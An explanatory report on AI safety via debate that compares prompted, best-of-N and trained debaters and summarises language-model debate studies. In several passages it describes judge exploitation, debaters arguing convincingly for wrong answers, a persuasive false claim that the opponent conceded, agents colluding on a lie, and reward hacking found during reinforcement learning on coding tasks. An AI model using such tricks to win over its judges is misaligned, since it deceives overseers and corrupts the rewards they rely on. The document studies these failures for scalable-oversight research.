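# Trained debaters compared with prompted and best-of-N debaters in language-model studies of AI debate

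## The debate game and why it was proposed as a way of training

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two copies of a model argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

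Training from human feedback works well enough when a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or at least recognise it. Few people can do a backflip, for example, but most can tell a good one from a bad one. The method is less reliable when an answer looks right but contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to judge whether the criticism is correct, which may require another critic. In the debate game Irving and colleagues proposed, the agents keep attacking each other's claims until the point in dispute is simple enough for a human to settle.

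### The game and the hopes built on it

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: what one agent gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

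Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The agents follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant about the two places, and an agent that switches halfway to recommending Hawaii loses.

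The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large for anyone to read. A single path through that tree can stand in for the whole if two strong opponents chose it, each picking the branch that most damages the other's case. This depends heavily on both debaters being strong. If Bob had not known about expedited passports, for example, the judge would have gone to Alaska for a bad reason.

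Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain the role of training. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is a good one. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then ask for the reply to that, and so on to the end of the game, where counting the score is easy. In their view, AlphaZero is already a debate system, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. It became strong through self-play, in which the program plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results of both sides. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched, which debate needs because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. It also makes the task harder at the right pace, because the opponent improves whenever the program does. The analogy is weakest at the judge, because a person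 can misjudge who won a debate, while the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly.

A result from complexity theory formally supports the proposal. It models the human judge as a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm *H* that outputs yes or no. Alone, *H* can settle a question *q* only if it belongs to P, the class of easy problems. If one agent may supply a supporting statement *x* for *H* to check, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds". These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", alternating between the two. When the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with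 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on the half he chose, and after about *n* rounds a claim about 2ⁿ numbers has shrunk to a claim about one, which the judge can check. The theorem assumes that the judge, though limited, makes no errors. It also assumes optimal play, because Alice's false claim can go undetected if Bob points to the wrong half.

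No theorem covers debate with human judges and real models, so the proposal rests on the paper's central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own. They also hope that gradient descent, the ordinary way of adjusting a model's weights, can find approximate equilibria through self-play and that training stays stable around them. Finally, they hope that agents at equilibrium are about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid the method.

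The paper describes several ways these hopes could fail. Both agents might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to the first agent that starts lying again. No practical system reaches optimal play, so behaviour near the equilibrium matters, and the paper acknowledges that it has no solid argument about that behaviour. Judges may favour what they already believe. One section addresses the worry that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. It responds that the obvious fix, rewarding both agents when both seem honest, would let them collude on a consistent lie.

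### What the debate is for

The 2018 paper proposed debate as a way to train a model, with the debates supplying the reward. After training, a user asks a question and the model answers it without an opponent, an exchange of statements or a judge. According to the paper, "At test time it suffices to stop after step 2", the step in which the model answers. Someone may still choose to run a debate to strengthen the answer. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates.

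Debate can also be used at inference time to reach a verdict on a particular question. Two instances of an existing model argue over the answer, and a person or a weaker model reads the transcript and decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) framed their study this way in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asking whether debate can help weaker judges evaluate stronger models.

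Debate used as an aid should be judged mainly by judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the correct answer, while debate used as a training method should be judged by the accuracy of the answers the model gives on its own. The two measures are connected because a judge who is often wrong gives bad rewards during training. But a debate at the time of use can raise judge accuracy without improving the model's own answers, since it doesn't change the model's weights.

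### The first experiment had no trained debaters

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge has 6 (or 4, in a harder version). The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from that many randomly chosen pixels. It picks whichever of the two named digits it scores higher.

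The judge identifies the digit 59.4% of the time from 6 random pixels. When the debaters choose the pixels, the honest debater wins 88.9% of the games. With 4 pixels, the figures are 48.2% and 85.2%.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the unaided judge has to choose among ten digits and the judge of a debate only between two. However, the experimenters also let the liar try all nine false digits on each image and counted a win if any of them succeeded. The paper also has a version in which the liar names no digit in advance and wins whenever the judge's best guess out of ten is wrong. This comparison is closer to like-for-like, and the gains are smaller. The judge's accuracy rises from 59.4% to 74.4% with 6 pixels, and from 48.2% to 59.7% with 4. The judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9, probably because the debaters could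 not reveal the black pixels that would show a digit is not an 8. This is a small early case of judge exploitation, in which a debater wins through the judge's systematic errors.

The judge was the only trained network in the image experiment, although Irving says in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), that "you train debaters" to choose which parts of the image to show. As the paper's third section describes, the debaters picked their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that plays out many possible continuations of a game and keeps the move that comes out best. They ran 10,000 playouts per move and consulted the judge at the end of each. According to the paper, the game was simple enough to play without training even a heuristic to guide the search. Because the debaters were not trained, the result bears on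 the first hope, that honesty wins under strong play, but does not show whether gradient descent would find such play.

### The reading task and the roles

Most later work with language models uses a reading test instead of images. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions on English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The question writers read each text in full first. One group of annotators then answered without a time limit, while another had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most of the timed group answered incorrectly, about half of the total. The majority vote of the untimed annotators was correct on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the HARD subset.

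Debate researchers reduce each question to two options, the right answer and the wrong one that annotators found most tempting. The debaters can read the story behind the question, usually old science fiction, but the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge sees the debaters' arguments and short quotations that software has checked are verbatim, at most 1.8% of an average story per round. This information asymmetry stands in for a future in which the debaters are smarter than the judge.

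*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a question about why the family in a story is travelling together. One debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to have many children and build a community. The other argues that they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. The judge, here a language model, must choose between the two answers without having read the story. Each debater has an assigned side, an answer it must defend whether or not it is correct, so one of the two has to argue for the wrong motive.

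The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it and had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, to represent a worst case of training from human feedback in which the human cannot tell true answers from false ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this makes consultancy a rather easy baseline to beat. A judge who answers the question unaided is a tougher baseline.

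Assigning sides departs from the 2018 design, in which Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose their own answers, even the same answer, so that the game would not force any agent to lie. They did fix the sides in their own experiments, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. Fixing the sides is a reasonable way to test the game, but when the experimenter supplies both answers, the model gives none of its own that training could improve.

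In another version of debate, a proposer gives its own answer and a critic assesses or attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the proposer, Alice, writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the critic, Bob, writes a critique of it. A weaker model, the judge, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the votes are that it is right, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Proposer accuracy, the share of problems Alice actually gets right, is separate from the judge's votes.

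### The game without the training

Most language-model studies of debate from 2023 to 2025 used the debate game without training the debaters. Some researchers instructed an existing model to debate and used its output as written. Others had the model write several arguments and kept the one that scored as most persuasive. Neither method changed the debater's weights. The term "self-play" can be misleading here, because Khan and colleagues use it for matches between two copies of the same model, with no learning from the result.

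Kenton and colleagues (2024) treat results from untrained debaters as a "proxy" for how useful debate would be as a training signal, and they state that they offer no direct evidence on debate as a training protocol. They defend studying untrained debaters first as sensible, since one would want to know how the game plays out before training on it. They also note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training, which untrained debaters have not done.

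Studies of AI debate have usually used untrained debaters, although Ansh Radhakrishnan reported on trained ones in 2023 and Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs in 2024. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) still assigned sides to an off-the-shelf model, Claude Opus 4.5. They collected 507 verdicts from humans and more than 75,000 from language models, but did not use any of them to train a debater.

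## Prompting, best-of-N sampling and training: how each makes a debater stronger

How well an off-the-shelf debater argues depends on its instructions. Researchers can strengthen it by selecting among its outputs, by training it on pairs of better and worse speeches, or by training it with reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts. Together with plain prompting, these methods give four levels of optimisation pressure, meaning how far selection or training has pushed a debater's behaviour towards winning. The levels differ in what changes, what earns a reward, and whether a trick that works on one question makes the debater better on the next.

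### Prompting and selection

Prompting influences a debater only through its instructions, which make some outputs more likely than others. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, prompts its critic to argue that a proposed program is wrong, to give an input on which the program fails if possible, and never to concede. The procedure uses no reward, so the model learns nothing from winning or losing. A researcher may improve the prompt after reading some debates, and the new prompt then applies to every question.

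A best-of-N debater writes N arguments for each turn and uses the one that scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". The scorer determines what the debater gets better at. Khan and colleagues showed each argument to the judge with a placeholder in the opponent's turn, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to pick the most persuasive argument. Arcadia Alignment calls both methods "greedy proxies", in contrast to its own procedure, which also plays out the opponent's replies. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so the model starts the next question with the same tendencies and has to write another N arguments.

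### The arithmetic of best-of-N

The effect of this selection has an exact formula. Take a pool of *N* arguments that a scorer has ranked without ties, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best, and draw *n* of them at random with replacement. (From here on, *n* is the number of draws and *N* the size of the pool.) The best draw has rank *r* or lower only if every draw does, which happens with probability (*r*/*N*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that every draw ranks below *r* gives the probability that best-of-*n* returns the item of rank *r*:

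P(*r*) = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

Arcadia Alignment uses pools of 50 answers and often reports results at *n* = 10. At that setting, the top answer is chosen 18.3% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. One of the best ten answers is chosen 89% of the time, and an answer in the middle of the ranking (*r* = 25) is chosen 0.03% of the time. Once the answers in the pool are scored, an experimenter can calculate results for other values of *n* without sampling again.

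If the items are a proposer's answers, proposer accuracy is the sum of P(*r*) over the correct ones. It rises with *n* when the scorer ranks correct answers high. But as *n* grows, the probability concentrates on the top-ranked item. If that item is a wrong answer that the judge favors, accuracy on the question eventually falls to zero.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a general version of the formula and correct a common error about how far best-of-*n* moves a model from its starting point. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Earlier papers took the divergence to be exactly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, but this is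 only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as *n* increases.

The bound is close to exact when every output is improbable, as with paragraphs of argument, which a model hardly ever repeats word for word. It is about 1.4 nats at *n* = 10, 1.8 at *n* = 16 and 5.9 at *n* = 1,000, so taking a hundred times as many samples increases the divergence only about fourfold. Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-*n* output outscores a single ordinary output at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 91% at *n* = 10. That limit applies to scores from a single scorer, not to debate win rates.

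### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), changes the model's weights. Its data are pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one marked as the winner and the other as the loser. For a debater, the pairs can come from self-play: the judge scores the speeches, and the better of two for the same turn becomes the winner. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

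−log σ( β [ log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

Here *w* is the winning speech, *l* is the losing one, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the probability of the winning speech relative to the losing one rises above its level in the frozen copy. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even while both speeches become less likely, provided the losing speech's probability drops faster. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with a modified version of this loss.

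*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Its main drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that it can learn only from preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods (the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models) can use any reward. The preferred speeches can contain only arguments that the model wrote while producing the pairs. But what the model learns from them carries over to new questions, because it uses the same weights for every question. If the judge preferred speeches that opened with a quotation in debates about a hundred stories, the trained debater will tend to open with a quotation when it debates the next story.

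Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed set of pairs with a loop. The current model debates, the judge's verdict determines each side's reward, and an update makes outputs that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The updated model then produces the next batch of debates, so later updates build on behaviour that earlier updates made more common. As with DPO, the changes carry over to new questions.

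Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a fixed reward this problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* derives:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

In this formula, *r*(*y*) is the reward for output *y*, and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the pressure. With β = 0.1, the probability of an argument that the judge scores at 0.9 grows by a factor of e⁴, about 55, relative to one that scores 0.5.

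Best-of-*n* and this optimum both reweight the base model's outputs, so neither can produce an output that had zero probability. Best-of-*n* depends only on ranks and can multiply the probability of any output by at most *n*, because P(*r*) never exceeds *n*/*N*. The optimum's exponential weighting can multiply the probability of a high-reward output by any factor, until that output takes all the probability. The optimum is still an idealisation of debate training, because in self-play the reward for an argument depends on an opponent that is also changing.

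### A rare argument under sampling and under training

Suppose a debater has a style of argument that always persuades the judge but appears in only one sample in a thousand. For example, the debater might say that the opponent has already conceded. The chance that 16 samples contain this style is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Over a thousand questions, a best-of-16 debater would use it about 16 times, and would be no more likely to use it on the last question than on the first. The debater would need 693 samples per turn to use the style in half of the debates.

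Now give the style a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0, and apply the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. The probability of the style rises from 0.1% to 13% at β = 0.2, and to 96% at β = 0.1. (If ordinary arguments already earn 0.5, β has to be half as large for the same result.)

Training can find such a rare style because it combines results from many questions. A run that samples 512 debates per update will produce the style about once every two updates. Each time the style wins, training makes it slightly more likely on other questions where the model could use it. Later batches then contain more examples to reinforce, and the style can keep spreading until it is common.

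Something similar happens when models learn to program by reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes that let a model earn reward without solving the task. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the loophole. Some models that rarely exploited it before training found it and soon used it often, while others with a higher starting rate took much longer. The time of onset for the same starting model also varied widely with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem.

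Deng and colleagues then built a simulator in which outcomes on one problem can change behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a model with 4 billion. Its median prediction was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model. The model in these experiments had no judge to persuade, so the results bear on debate only by analogy. They are still evidence against forecasting a training run from starting frequencies alone, since even the simulator had to be fitted to some small training runs.

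### How well best-of-N predicts reinforcement learning

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic comparison of best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, and it used models of the GPT-3 generation. It studied how true quality changes as a model is optimised ever harder against an imperfect scorer. Human labels were expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and its score counted as the "gold" measure of quality. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the 6-billion-parameter model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-*n* or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the gold score. In a debate, the judge corresponds to the proxy and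 the correct answer to the gold score.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. The researchers chose the curve's form after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then checked it with an experiment up to *n* = 60,000.

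Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-*n* searches close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning begins where the last one ended. A model can also change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise, so 1.4 nats from best-of-10 and 1.4 nats from training are not the same amount of optimisation. Beirami and colleagues cite later studies in which best-of-*n* also gave more improvement than reinforcement learning for the same divergence.

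Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when they compared gold scores at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-N, but it reached a higher peak gold score. This similarity is the best reason to use best-of-N to predict the effects of training. Arcadia Alignment relies on it and suggests that the slope of accuracy against win rate is more likely to carry over to training than the level of accuracy, but also calls the correspondence "subtle" when there are two players. Gao and colleagues tested a single model against a frozen scorer, so their result does not cover an opponent that learns to exploit the same scorer.

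Best-of-N also selects separately on each question, whereas training might favour a trick that works on the judge whatever the question. Arcadia Alignment calls this "universal judge-hacking" and acknowledges that it cannot use its method to study how behaviour generalises across questions.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends part of the 2022 result. It fits the 2022 reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold score to measure quality, and finds a good fit. Too much preference training can therefore make a model worse, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

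Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the true reward grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed divergence. Once *K* passes about log *M*, increasing it further brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. When data are plentiful, their upper bound on the gain is σ√(2*K*), where σ is the spread of the true reward. Doubling the bound for best-of-10 therefore requires four times the divergence, which means raising the number of samples from 10 to about 740.

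The law held for best-of-N and for policy tilting, which shifts probability towards responses with high proxy scores. But tilting is closer to the exponential formula than to an actual training run, so this agreement is weak evidence about how well best-of-N predicts the results of training.

### Three kinds of experiment without training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to learn what they can from inference-only experiments, which don't change the model's weights. The simplest method is to run debates with the existing model and measure, for example, how often the judge is right or how closely the proposer's reward tracks the correctness of its answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment with an off-the-shelf model provides measurements of this kind.

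Such statistics can indicate whether training will at first raise or lower accuracy. In the exponential formula above, the initial rate at which accuracy on a question changes with 1/β equals the covariance between reward and correctness. Suppose 60% of the proposer's answers are right, and right answers receive a reward of 0.7 while wrong ones receive 0.5. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so raising 1/β from 0 to 1 improves accuracy by nearly five percentage points. Beyond that point the model writes different arguments, and the covariance may shrink or turn negative.

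Researchers can approximate a more strongly optimised debater by sampling many debates on the same question and reweighting them, either by best-of-*n* or by exp(*r*/β). This covers only arguments that the starting model produces often enough to sample, and the estimates become noisy when winning arguments are rare. Training can reach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, through a series of small changes that each make the next more likely.

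Researchers can also optimise the text that the model reads. In prompt optimisation, they search for instructions that make the debater win more often. With in-context reinforcement learning, they show the model its earlier attempts and rewards and let it try again. These methods can move a model well away from its default behaviour, and a good prompt can carry over to new questions. But both methods change the model's input rather than its weights, and may lead to different tricks for winning than training by gradient descent would.

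### Debate training with no judge to persuade

Some papers train models on a different kind of "debate", called multi-agent debate for reasoning. Several instances of a model solve a problem separately, read one another's solutions and revise their own, and a majority vote usually decides the answer. The instances cooperate, and none has to persuade a judge. Whether such a paper trains debaters in this report's sense depends on where the reward comes from.

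In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model with self-debate reinforcement learning. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers then put two of them into a new prompt and ask the model to weigh both and answer again. Every solution, in either round, earns +1 if its final answer matches the answer key and −1 if not. This is a form of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an answer key or another automatic check supplies the reward.

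Liu and colleagues build on an earlier theoretical result that, under a simple model of belief updating, exchanging answers in multi-agent debate leaves each agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged. The exchange helps only if the agents' own criticism of what they read tends to favour the truth. Training with the answer key is meant to create that tendency, while in debate before a judge, the judge's verdicts would have to create it.

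Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, train a single model on the results of debates between agents, without an answer key or a judge. The agents debate for up to five rounds, and if they still disagree, a majority vote settles the answer. The model then trains with GRPO, earning 2 points for matching the group's answer, 0.5 for following the required format and up to 0.5 for brevity. One round of this training raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a difficult set of mathematics problems, by an average of 8.92 percentage points across six models.

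Rewarding agents for agreement trains them towards a wrong answer whenever the group settles on one. In early trials with a standard debate prompt, Srivastava and colleagues found that agents often dropped a correct answer to copy a confident wrong one. This happened in 28% of debates between three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers reduced the copying by requiring agents to criticise two of their peers' solutions and to add a new reasoning step whenever they changed their answer.

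## What studies with prompted and best-of-N debaters found

### People and GPT-4 on the same questions

The earliest encouraging result came from human debaters. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from the university's debate team, to argue about QuALITY questions and judge one another's debates. In other sessions, people judged debates by GPT-4, which was given instructions but not optimised further. Judges could end a debate whenever they liked. Their score rose with the probability they placed on the right answer and fell slightly with each extra round.

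Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. Two GPT-4 debaters together quoted 127 new characters of the story per round, out of a possible 500, while two human debaters quoted 362. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans. Judges scored GPT-4 at 1.6 and the humans at 2.5 on a five-point scale for how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments.

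GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, which made its consultancies look better than they should. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions.

Michael and colleagues see a trend in these four figures, with accuracy rising in debate (from 78% to 84%) and falling in consultancy (from 80% to 74%) as debaters become more skilled. The evidence is weak because each trend rests on only two points, and the GPT-4 results do not differ significantly from the human ones. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 only in the last months of data collection, so the conditions ran at different times. They acknowledge that a better prompt might have produced a better debater, and that their human liars may have missed strategies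 that would defeat an honest opponent. They argue that finding such strategies would take more optimisation pressure.

### Choosing arguments against a placeholder

Khan and colleagues applied some of that pressure without training the debaters. They used the same kind of reading question, with debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. Each debate had three rounds, and both sides wrote their speeches at the same time. The researchers kept each speech between 70 and 150 words because the judge models favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker.

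A best-of-16 debater in this study writes 16 candidate speeches for its turn. Software checks the quotations in each speech against the story and marks them as verified or unverified. Each candidate is then added to its own copy of the transcript. The opponent has not yet spoken in that round, so a fixed sentence stands in for its speech: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, reads each transcript and outputs A or B. The debater uses the candidate for which GPT-4-Turbo assigns the highest log probability to the debater's side.

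The placeholder makes the test rather easy. In a published example about a narrator's opinion of a supposed alien, two candidate speeches received log probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048 (probabilities of 99.98% and 95%). Both were close to 100%, so the choice depended on a small difference. A speech can score well this way and still fail when a real opponent answers it. From the second round on, the test is somewhat harder because the transcript includes the opponent's earlier speeches.

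The researchers also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic that can read the story writes several criticisms of a draft speech, a scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the speech in response. This made debaters more persuasive than plain debaters, but it helped less than best-of-N. Debaters arguing for the wrong answer sometimes could not address the criticism, and then they tended to concede. Concessions inflate judge accuracy because even an unskilled judge can reject a side that has conceded.

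With best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters, a GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. The model judge scored 48% and the human judges 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 54% and 78% respectively when they judged consultancies. GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% when it could read the story itself. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations accounted for 67% of the human judges' errors in debates, which suggests that the honest side could still improve.

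### Persuasiveness and judge accuracy

The more important question for training is whether accuracy rises as debaters get better at winning. To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both assignments because some answers are easier to defend. The ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂ of two debaters then predict the first one's win rate:

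win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Plain Claude 2.1 has a rating of zero by definition. Best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 across the model judges, so it should beat plain Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates. Calculating these ratings doesn't require an answer key, so researchers could use them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Twenty debaters, made from the four models with different amounts of selection and refinement, competed in a tournament on 291 questions. The researchers gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judge accuracy rose strongly with the debater's rating.

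When a debater faces its own copy, its general skill helps both sides equally, so the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the debater's rating when arguing the true side and its rating when arguing the false side. By the Elo formula, a 200-point gap in favor of the true side gives an accuracy of 76%. More persuasive debaters therefore help the judge only if the extra persuasiveness benefits the true side more than the false one. In these debates it did, and accuracy also rose with persuasiveness for two other judge models.

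Part of this trend comes from comparing different models, though. The underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than the amount of selection did, and GPT-4-Turbo probably finds the right passage in a story more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo does, regardless of how persuasive it is. A fairer test compares the same model at different values of N, and accuracy rose there too, for both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

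The trend is less clear among the strongest debaters. GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped improving beyond best-of-16, but the best-of-32 debater also sampled at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied, so the plateau may not be due to N alone. Kenton and colleagues (2024) write of the same results that accuracy increases with Elo "though perhaps less so for stronger debaters". The evidence is therefore least clear for the debaters closest to what training would produce.

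Khan and colleagues also tried selecting speeches with GPT-4-Base while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo did both, and less closely linked to debater skill. Selecting speeches the judge itself preferred therefore helped it find the truth, at least up to 16 samples. If this selection had exploited the judge's weaknesses, it would have made the judge less accurate.

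Much of debate's success on this task came from a tool that verified quotations, which stopped debaters from inventing evidence. In a separate test, the researchers removed either the quotations or the free text from the speeches. Judges were least accurate with free text alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding free text to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead.

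### Consultancy as a comparison

In consultancy, by contrast, consultants became more persuasive and the judge became less accurate as N rose, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left less room for selection to improve those arguments.

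A weakness in the judge may have widened the gap between debate and consultancy. When the researchers extended the sessions to as many as six rounds, accuracy in consultancy rose, while debate did best after one or two rounds. They hypothesise that the judge was sycophantic (too ready to agree with the consultant) and became less so as it asked more questions. If so, a more sceptical judge could have reduced debate's advantage in the standard three-round comparison. The large gains over the unaided judge do not depend on the comparison with consultancy.

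### Other tasks and another way of selecting

In the reading task, the judge cannot see the decisive evidence, so even a mediocre debater can help by revealing some of it. Khan and colleagues had already found that this might explain much of the benefit. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten ordinary benchmarks, with nothing hidden from the judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of them. GPT-4 debaters also did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge.

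Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with nothing hidden, and the last combined questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

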